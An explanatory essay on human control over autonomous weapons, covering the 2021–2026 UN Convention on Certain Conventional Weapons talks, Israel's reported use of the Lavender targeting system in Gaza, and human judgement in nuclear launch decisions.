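Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

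A group of government experts then spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a text that might become an agreement. Its draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed ways to achieve it:

- People should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human should assess the legal obligations.
- They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks it can make by itself.
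- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.
- Somebody should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

None of this would have required a person to approve each attack. People could make all the judgements before launch, as long as they could anticipate and limit what the weapon would do.

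The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after Russia and the United States insisted on late changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The loss of predictability matters most, because a commander can hardly exercise judgement before launching a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

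The wording about control may also have become weaker. Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the chair instead speaks of "control and human judgment". Turkey stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form.

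The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its president had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reported that Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be binding. The outcome was closest to the European proposal. The experts are mandated to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028 on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

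About 100 countries had supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. They argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. It does, but states disagree widely about what it requires when no person selects the target. The ICRC thinks the law needs specific prohibitions. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for any, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

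| Standard | What people must do | Could a weapon pick human targets by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Keep "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Yes, usually after senior review |
| Experts' report (September 2026) | Exercise control and human judgement so that use complies with the law of war | Yes, if the attack is lawful |
| ICRC's proposal (August 2026) | The same, and use the weapon only against objects that are military by nature | No |
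| Anthropic's position | Make the final decision to use force | No |

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would probably not bind the countries building the most advanced weapons. The landmine treaty led many armies to destroy their stocks, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

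### Approving targets in twenty seconds

None of these definitions of an autonomous weapon covers software that proposes people to kill and waits for an officer's approval. The best-documented example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

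According to these officers, Lavender scored almost every adult man in Gaza on how likely he was to be a militant, and at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were right. The army then let officers treat the system's output almost as an order, without requiring them to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and handled dozens a day.

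At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. If the 10% error rate held, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong, and checking for a man's voice would catch only the errors that involved women. Suppose instead that an officer spent half an hour reading the evidence on each person. The list would take 18,500 hours, so 20 officers working ten hours a day would need about three months. (The army did not attack everyone on the list.)

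The Israeli army disputes this account. It told reporters that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot test what they said. They also said that superiors allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, which was a human policy that a slower review would not have changed.

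Still, the number of targets alone can make approval nominal, whatever an army's rules require. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that a related system could produce 100 targets in Gaza in a day, where people had once produced 50 in a year. That is a more than 700-fold increase, and no army can expand its supply of careful reviewers to match. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, and an officer deciding on the sixtieth name of a shift has presumably used up much of it. Reviewers also know that the system is usually right, which encourages automation bias. A Straits Times column on human oversight said that it can be more dangerous to believe wrongly that humans are in control than to know that they are not.

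An army that wanted its officers' approval to be meaningful could allow each officer a fixed number of decisions per shift and hold back the rest of the list. It would lose some targets, which is serious when rockets are in the air but much less so when the target is a man asleep at home, as many of Lavender's targets reportedly were. The army could also test its reviewers with planted errors, as a hospital can.

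More software might also help. In 2026 a strike on the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies in target data for a person to examine. Unlike a system such as Lavender, which mostly gives reviewers reasons to proceed, this kind of AI gives them a reason to stop a strike.

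### Nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

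Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, so his case illustrates supervisory judgement well. It is only one case, and another officer might have passed the warning on. But with nuclear weapons, researchers cannot run a trial like MASAI or use a fleet of test vehicles to learn how often a machine errs. A single false launch could kill millions of people, while waiting for a human usually takes minutes. The argument for human control is therefore stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other weapon.

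The best argument against requiring a human decision to launch nuclear weapons is that there may be no time to make one. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence scholars, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster missiles could destroy the leadership before it had time to respond. They suggested that the United States consider an AI-based system able to order retaliation according to decisions the president had made in advance. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for a similar reason, though it reportedly kept a few officers in the process. Submarines can also protect a country's ability to retaliate, because they are hard to destroy in a first strike, and they do not create the risk that software will start a war by mistake.

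The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement China had made with the United States. The two leaders did not define human control or agree on a way to check it.

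There is no public sign that the two countries have since turned the sentence into a treaty or agreed on inspections, which would be difficult because neither would let the other examine its launch software. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

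The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning a leader would base it on. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. An AI could help in that time by ruling out sunlight on clouds as the cause, or do harm by presenting a false attack with great confidence. Petrov could check the satellite warning against independent radar. If the same software processed the satellite and radar data and generated the president's advice, the president would have no independent source to check it against.
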